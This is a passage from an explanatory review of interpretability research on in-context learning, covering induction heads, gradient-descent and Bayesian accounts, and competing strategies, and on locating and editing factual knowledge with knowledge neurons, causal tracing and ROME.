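In the billion-parameter models, forward copying lowered the average on the ten extractive tasks from about 20% to 16%, and on the other nine tasks from about 20% to 14%. The extractive tasks are the ones that extra practice at copying should be most likely to help.

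Whether this separates induction heads from few-shot learning depends on the size of the model. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets had the effect Sabry and Belz intended on induction heads, which appeared in earlier layers and, with the mixed snippets, in slightly greater numbers. But few-shot scores did not reliably improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger early peaks, and 12 heads with some induction activity against six for forward copying. It also had the best few-shot scores. This is the only size with a large difference in performance, and the two measures moved in the same direction. The abstract's statement that the snippets "reliably" increased induction-head activity does not hold for the largest models.

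Sabry and Belz also ablated the strongest induction head in each layer. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered the average score on the 19 tasks by 19.5% after training on natural text, by 14.5% after forward copying and by 8.7% after mixed copying. Ablating random heads lowered these scores by 4.0%, 2.6% and 4.0%. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect in a model without being necessary, or "load-bearing". The extra training on copying may have produced several heads that can replace one another.

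The distinction is sound, but the ablations leave some doubt about how it applies here. They did not spare function-vector heads, so they are open to the same objection as the earlier experiments on induction heads. They also explain little of the difference between the mixtures. Without its strongest induction heads, the natural-text model would still score about 16%, more than any intact model trained with snippets.

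The lost natural text may explain more. Total training was the same, so every snippet replaced ordinary language, and all the models trained with snippets were worse at predicting held-out text. In the billion-parameter models, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 14.9 with snippets and 14.1 without. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that replacing natural text could account for part of the result. A control that replaced the same amount of text with random tokens that never repeat would separate the effect of copying practice from the effect of having less language to learn from.

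## Mathematical constructions of in-context learning

Research on induction heads and function vectors started from components found inside models. Other researchers started from mathematics, asking which known learning method could turn a few examples into a prediction and whether a transformer could carry it out without changing its weights. Two proposals became influential: gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, and Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains.

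### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Gradient descent finds the small change to a model's weights that would reduce its error fastest, then takes a step in that direction. An attention layer can produce the effect of such a step, according to a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their task is linear regression. In its simplest form, the prompt gives N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the learner has to find a W for which y = Wx. The average squared error is

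L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives

W = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and η is 0.4. Then W = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. This is correct because both examples follow y = 2x.

The layer can reach the same answer without ever storing W, because

W × query = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × query)

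Each xᵢ is a key, and each yᵢ is the information to collect. The first example matches the query with a strength of 1 × 3 = 3 and contributes 2 × 3 = 6. The second matches with a strength of 2 × 3 = 6 and contributes 4 × 6 = 24. The total is 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 6.

The construction needs linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights sum to one. With ordinary attention, match strengths of 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would return 3.9, a weighted average of 2 and 4. No such average can equal 6, although the layer could rescale the result afterwards.

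The step size here is also convenient. If both examples were (1, 2), the same step size would give W = 0.8 after one step, 1.28 after two, and 1.57 after three. Each step requires another layer, so a deeper model can get closer to the right answer.

At about the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved a similar result for transformers with ordinary attention and MLPs. They also proved that a transformer can carry out ridge regression, which solves for the best weights directly while penalizing large ones. Since the same architecture can run both algorithms, we cannot tell from the proofs which one a trained model uses.

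### Inferring the task

In the Bayesian account, a model learns many tasks during pretraining and uses the examples to work out which one it is facing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models acquire this skill because documents are consistent. To predict the next sentence of a biography, for example, it helps to have recognized that the text is a biography. For a set of separate tasks, the prediction is

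P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks.

Imagine a model that knows only two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. Lists of capitals make up 20% of its training text and lists of largest cities 80%. Under either task, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and, where the two cities differ, the other city 0.1. The table shows what it would predict for Canada as the examples accumulate:

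| Examples so far | P(task is capitals) | P("Ottawa") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| France: Paris | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Turkey: Ankara added | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Brazil: Brasília added | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so the first example doesn't distinguish between the two tasks. Ankara is nine times as likely under the capital task as under the largest-city task, which raises the odds of the capital task from 0.25 to 2.25.

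A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text because it jumps between unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning still works for text generated by hidden Markov models, in which each token depends on a hidden state that changes from step to step. With enough examples, the predictions become as good as possible, provided that each example reveals more about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. The proof assumes a model that already predicts its training text perfectly, so it describes what such a model would output but not which components would produce that output.

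### From "can" to "does"

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that researchers were using results about what transformers can do as evidence of what language models actually do. It helps to separate three claims about any proposed algorithm:

1. A transformer with suitable weights can run it.
2. A small transformer trained on the task learns to run it.
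3. A language model pretrained on ordinary text runs it when given a few-shot prompt.

The constructions show that a transformer with suitable weights can implement gradient descent in context, but not that training would find those weights. A model trained only on regression problems may also learn a method that a model trained on web pages never would.

### Small models trained on the task

The evidence that small models learn gradient descent is strongest for the simplest architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, and its error was identical to that of one well-tuned gradient step. They then rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with the weights from the construction, and the error stayed the same. Averaging the weights of two networks that work differently would normally ruin performance, so this is evidence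 that the trained layer and the construction share a mechanism as well as an output. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the match by showing that a layer of this type can do no better than one gradient step.

The match between transformers and gradient descent becomes looser as the models become more realistic. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could reproduce these transformers' behaviour only with a modified algorithm, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was worse with ordinary attention.

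Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers on problems with eight-dimensional inputs and found that the algorithm that best matched the models' behavior depended on depth. One-layer models most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the exact solution. The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent is therefore a poor summary even for this one task.

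When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the model's predictions followed the Bayesian optimum. For regression with normally distributed weights and noise, that optimum is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. The penalty that best fit the model's predictions rose with the noise, as expected.

Matching predictions cannot always identify an algorithm, because least squares, Bayesian inference and many steps of gradient descent all give the same answer on noise-free data with enough examples. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained separate small networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from the transformer's internal states. The probes recovered the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ around layer 7 and the solved weights around layer 12, the order in which either algorithm would compute them. But the transformer stored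 both in a more complicated form than the constructions use, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary.

Xie and colleagues tested the Bayesian account on artificial text generated from a mixture of hidden tasks. Models trained on this text learned from examples in the prompt, and removing the hidden tasks from the training data largely removed the ability. Larger models learned better from prompts even when their pretraining loss was the same, which conflicts with Du and colleagues' finding that loss determines performance regardless of size. LSTMs, an older kind of network that can work without attention heads, also learned in context, so something other than an induction head produced the ability in those networks.

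### Pretrained language models

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They gave the model up to eight examples in a prompt, then fine-tuned it on the same examples and tested it without them in the prompt. In another test, they fine-tuned only part of a single layer, where a hidden regression model was most likely to be according to the earlier papers.

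On four classification datasets, prompting and fine-tuning usually gave different results. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 36–49% accuracy, generally lower than prompting. It needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%. The model's ten most likely tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

A gradient step on the whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in ten ways, LLaMA's predictions changed. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) argues that the mismatch disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, because later steps then depend on earlier ones. Gradient descent can then be sensitive to order, but Shen and colleagues had also measured two such variants, and LLaMA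 was still much more sensitive than either.

The simplest Bayesian account also has trouble explaining why the order of examples matters. Under that account, swapping Turkey and Brazil in the example about capitals would leave the final probabilities unchanged. Xie and colleagues' theory allows order to matter because the joins between examples affect the probabilities, and their artificial models were also sensitive to order.

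Shen and colleagues' objection about sparsity is weaker. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compute keys and queries are zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the product of the two matrices has to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

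The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model's internal states contain a small learner. Shen and colleagues could not search every subset of weights for such a learner, and fine-tuning part of a layer for 200 passes only roughly imitates one. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", a much more modest claim than the one in their title.

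Direct evidence for the Bayesian account in pretrained models is also thin. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that such models can learn the kind of process Xie and colleagues used in their theory. The account predicts this result, but other methods of prediction could also produce it.

### Competition between strategies

Later studies of small models examined when each of several algorithms takes over, rather than looking for a single one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They varied the number of chains in the training data from four to 2,048.

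A model can predict such a sequence by identifying which training chain it came from and using that chain's memorized probabilities. It can also estimate the probabilities from counts in the sequence so far, which works even for chains it has never seen. Either approach can use counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four strategies. Park and colleagues found that a weighted mix of the four reproduced the models' predictions almost exactly.

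The diversity of the training data determined which strategy dominated. After 839 training steps, models trained on fewer than 64 chains did well on those chains and badly on new ones. Above 64, the difference nearly vanished. But with 128 chains, the model went back to recalling its training chains as training continued, and its ability to handle new ones faded. Examining only the finished model would not reveal that it once had this ability.

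Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a separate circuit for each strategy in the same kind of model. Estimating from pairs used an induction head. Recalling from pairs used a different circuit, which pools information from the whole sequence into a representation of the chain and uses it to adjust the later layers. They found two thresholds in the number of chains:

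- Below the lower threshold, the recall circuit forms first and the model never learns to estimate from pairs.
- Between the two, the induction head forms first but eventually gives way to recall.
- Above the upper threshold, the model cannot store all the chains and keeps estimating.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the competition as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After T training steps, they give the odds that a model recalls instead of estimating as

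log(odds) = γT^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here ΔL is how much better recalling predicts the training data, C is a penalty for its greater complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the models. Early in training C dominates, so the model estimates. As T grows, the advantage of recalling accumulates and can exceed the penalty. More tasks make recalling more complex, so the switch comes later. With only three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the models' outputs on three artificial tasks, including linear regression, where R² was 0.97. Wider models switched to recall more readily.

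The two groups differ on what happens at high diversity. Wurgaft and colleagues still saw a slow drift towards recall, though their formula allows the switch to take arbitrarily long. Gibson and colleagues expect no switch above their upper threshold. In practice, a very slow drift would be hard to distinguish from none.

The link between diversity and generalization also appears in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rose as the model trained on 10 prompts but fell steadily when it trained on 100.

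Competing strategies can share parts. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label, from the same class as one of the two. The labels never changed during training, so a model could either copy the label from the matching example or memorize each character's label. To see which strategy a model used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt.

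At first the models followed the swapped labels, so they were learning from the prompt. Later they gave the memorized label, as long as it appeared in the prompt. During this switch, the second-layer heads that had served as induction heads hardly changed, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. When Singh and colleagues gave the second layer its final weights at earlier points in training, the model went through nearly the same sequence of behaviours. Finding those second-layer heads in a finished model would therefore not show that it learns from its prompt.

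Which circuit a transformer learns can depend on chance as well as data. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified theory of attention-only transformers in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They found that when several circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. All these results come from small models and artificial data, so the thresholds do not carry over to language models, whose training text contains an unknown number of tasks.

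### Rival explanations or different levels?

Akyürek and colleagues borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr between what a system computes and how. The Bayesian account describes what a model's predictions should be, given its training and the prompt. Gradient descent is a procedure for reaching a prediction, and an induction head is a component of the model. One model could fit all three descriptions.

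For simple sequences, there is good evidence that the Bayesian and induction-head accounts describe the same behaviour. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that an induction circuit can add a fixed number of imaginary observations to its counts by attending to a marker at the start of the text. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, and B has followed A three times out of four. Plain counting gives B a probability of 3/4. Adding one imaginary observation of each token gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 10), or about 0.29, which is the Bayesian answer if every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand. The predictions of trained transformers matched the Bayesian optimum.

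Gradient descent and induction also coincide in a special case. Suppose each input x is a token, represented by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and y is the token that followed it. The dot product of two inputs is 1 if they are the same token and 0 otherwise. After one gradient step from zero weights, the model's prediction adds up the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, which is what an induction head does. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar division of labour in a trained two-layer model that received inputs and labels as separate tokens. The first layer appeared to join each input to its label, and the second took the gradient step.

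The accounts differ on the tasks that made few-shot prompting famous, such as translation. A model must already have the word "maison" in its weights to give it as the French for "house", because no gradient step on "sea: mer" and "dog: chien" can teach it that. The examples can only help the model identify the task. This fits a Bayesian choice among known tasks, which the model could represent as a function vector. A hidden gradient step might still adjust the representation of the task, but it would not explain most of the ability.

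The Bayesian account fits more of the evidence partly because it rules out fewer results. Park and colleagues point out that recalling a known chain and estimating a new one are both Bayesian inference, with different assumptions about which chains are possible. Calling in-context learning Bayesian therefore predicts little until someone specifies those assumptions. Wurgaft and colleagues did so for their artificial tasks, so their results could have contradicted their version, but nobody has a comparable list of the tasks in a language model's training text.

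## Locating and editing facts

Researchers have also tried to find where a model's weights store knowledge like the French word for "house", though they have mostly studied simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The best-known answer is that MLP layers in the middle of the model store these facts, and that researchers can locate and edit them there. This answer developed over three studies between 2020 and 2022, each claiming more than the last.

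### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has nearly the same form as a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, it turns an input x into

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

where the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a key kᵢ, which determines what it responds to, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the output. The function f sets negative matches to zero.

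To see what the keys respond to, the team sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more often to meaning, such as a passage being about television shows.

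The evidence about the values was weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare.

A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so the output usually combined contributions from many neurons. Geva and colleagues claimed only that the neurons store patterns of text, which does not show that any one of them stores a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

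### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the step from patterns to facts. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value w̄ and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

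score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much P would fall if researchers set that neuron to zero. Like any ablation of a single component, the score can therefore miss neurons whose role other components can take over.

Dai and colleagues then kept the neurons that scored highly for several wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. The average was this low by design, because they had adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

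Changing these neurons gives better evidence. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The selected neurons clearly influence the answer, although most of its probability remained when they were zeroed.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adding the new answer's vector. The model gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. They presented the method as a proof of concept.

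### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in models that predict the next token. Their method, causal tracing, damages a model's information about the subject of a sentence and tests which internal states can repair the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its internal state at every token and layer.
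2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model no longer has reliable information about which landmark the sentence names.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one state with the saved clean version. The layers after it then compute as usual.

In GPT-J, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* The effect of a state is

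effect = P(Seattle, state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

For example, if restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, the effect would be 0.40, or about 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

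From these results they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add the properties the model has memorized about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. This conjecture became important when others tested the theory.

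Tracing the MLPs usually means restoring several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer has little effect. Hase and colleagues restored ten in their Space Needle example. The method is therefore better at finding a region of layers than a particular layer.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their theory with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into an output Wk. The key here is the set of activations of all the layer's neurons, so a fact does not need neurons of its own. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

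1. It runs the model on short texts ending in "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last subject token. The result is the key k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*.

The new matrix is

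Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. The change is "rank one" because it can push the layer's output in only one direction, v* − Wk*. For any other key k, the size of the push is

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For the Space Needle, s is 1, so the output is v*. If s is 0 for another subject, its output doesn't change. A landmark with s = 0.3 would get 30% of the change, so the edit could also affect what the model predicts about it.

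Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for testing edits. The table gives the percentage of cases in GPT-2 XL in which the desired answer was more probable than the alternative:

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
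| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning inserted the new fact but often changed the model's answers about similar subjects too. Editing knowledge neurons did little better than no edit. ROME's edits held across different wordings and left answers about most similar subjects unchanged. For instance, after an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as a physician but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

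It was reasonable to see this as support for the theory, because if a layer stores facts as key-value pairs, replacing one pair should change one fact. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, in the region they had identified by tracing. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

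The second step of ROME searches for any layer output that makes the model say "Paris", so it can find one that is strong enough to override information from elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but the original answer may have come from somewhere else.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured the tracing effect of each one at each layer. They then edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

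success = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, slightly negative instead of positive. In most other layers it was close to zero.

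They also calculated how much of the variance in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% needs careful reading because ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the difference between layers must therefore come from edits failing at the last layer. Nearly all other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

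This ceiling cannot account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases or similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or replaced ROME with fine-tuning. Across all combinations of editing method and task, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

### How averages hid the mismatch

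Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing, but they averaged each over many facts before comparing them. Both averages were highest in roughly the same part of the model. The invented figures below show how this can happen when tracing is no guide to editing:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 17 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
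| Facts 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fact 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Edit success at each layer is the same for all four facts, wherever tracing locates them. Tracing locates fact 4 at layer 17, for example, but that fact is still easier to edit at layer 6. The averages hide this mismatch because layer 6 scores highest on both measures, which makes tracing seem to have found the right place to edit.

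ROME and its later version MEMIT, which can spread an edit over several layers, work well when they edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

### Fact Forcing

Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make the model answer "Sweden". The new tasks included lowering the probability of "Spain", raising it, and training the model to give whatever answer it had produced when noise was added to the subject. None of these edits showed a useful link with tracing either.

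The fourth task, Fact Forcing, resembles tracing more closely. The researchers added noise to the university's name and then changed the weights until the model answered "Spain" anyway. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% of the variance beyond what the layer explained, compared with at most 1.5% in the other experiments. The gain was statistically significant but too small to be useful. Choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results.

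The link's reappearance suggests that the noise partly caused the mismatch. Tracing measures which states can repair a damaged input, while a normal edit has to change the answer to an undamaged one.

Hase and colleagues still accepted that early-to-middle MLP outputs at the last subject token play a part in factual recall. ROME also works best on average at that token, although they noted that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which need not be the best place to intervene.

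To explain why edits work in the "wrong" layers, they suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. If the suggestion is right, ROME's success at a particular layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, because an edit at another layer would have worked too. The same objection applies to other studies that used an intervention to confirm where a fact is stored, including the knowledge neurons study.

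### Grammar neurons and one-way edits

A method for finding where a model stores facts should give a different result for something that is not a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one.

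The search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It identified the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun. When the team set this neuron to zero, words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely, as did "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can also describe a singular one. The neuron seems to respond partly to the grammatical rule and partly to which words tend to occur together.

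The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons and were about as concentrated. The method therefore does not single out factual memory, but we would expect the same result if MLPs store both facts and grammar. Niu and colleagues also adjusted the cut-off until two to five neurons remained, so the small number of neurons is again weak evidence of concentration.

The neurons' weak control over the model's choices was more damaging. Zeroing them changed the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

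In tests, ROME's edits often lacked the consequences that a change in knowledge should have. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets of facts, ROME changed the target statement at least 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

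Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns of token use that do not amount to knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already written that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. A model could store the two directions separately, with both in its MLPs. Still, the failures show that an edit can pass the usual tests while changing much less than people would mean by changing a fact.

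*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Yanan Niu, 2026) shows the same gap in a more controlled experiment. Niu trained small transformers on invented facts and asked them two-step questions, such as where a person's employer is based. In ordinary transformers, edits similar to ROME's always changed the fact itself, but the new fact carried over to the two-step answer at most 3% of the time. In transformers with an added memory that several layers could read, it carried over 71–96% of the time. An edit seems to carry over only when later steps read the fact from the place the researcher edited.

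### Recall in stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from the subject of a sentence to the answer, using about 1,200 facts for each model. They blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a range of layers, then measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

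Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, and the effect came in earlier layers. From this and further tests, they described recall in three stages. For "Beats Music is owned by", these are:

1. Early MLP layers add many related properties to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music".
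2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use this information to pick out one property, "Apple", from the subject's vector.

To test the first stage, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into its 50 most likely tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. By the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, close to half did. Cancelling the output of ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. Reading internal vectors as tokens is only an approximation, but the difference is large.

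In the third stage, attention did much more than copy the most prominent property from the subject's vector. The model's final answer had typically ranked about 1,000th in that vector, yet it was the token that an attention layer promoted most strongly at the end of the prompt in 68.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

Some attention heads also stored the fact in their own weights. In 30% of these successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer. The original account now describes one stage of a longer process. MLPs still supply information about the subject, but they do so in early layers as well as middle ones.

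### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at how the model arrives at one answer. They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
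- Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and promote many countries.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs also promote many possible answers to the relation, such as countries.

None of these has to identify the answer alone. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the right answer can still come out on top:

| Added to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
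| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Subject heads often promote facts that are irrelevant to the question. For a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one subject head still promoted "basketball". This is hard to explain if heads extract only the requested property, as in the third stage of Geva and colleagues' account, but it makes sense if the model adds up clues about the subject and the relation. The two accounts are compatible on the first stage, since the subject heads read from the vector that the early MLPs enriched.

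Under the additive account, a choice of measure can also hide a mechanism. If a researcher measures only how far "Italy" is ahead of "Spain", the relation heads in the table seem to do nothing, because they raise both equally. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about the GPT-2 small circuit for "Mary" and "John". Comparing the logits of the two names helps explain how the model comes to favor one over the other, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

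The evidence comes mainly from one model and a small set of handwritten prompts. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, although it usually ranked first. Early results also suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, so the roles of different components may be less distinct in those models.

### Several paths to the same fact

In June 2026, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a subject before a model can recall a fact about it. They studied 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their search works as follows:

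1. Find the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of "Angela Merkel". To do this, they copy the name's vectors at that layer into all later layers and check that the model still answers "German".
2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and save the internal states.
3. Send Merkel's starting vectors directly to a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with the states for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.
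4. Make the longest jump that works, then repeat from there until the path is complete.

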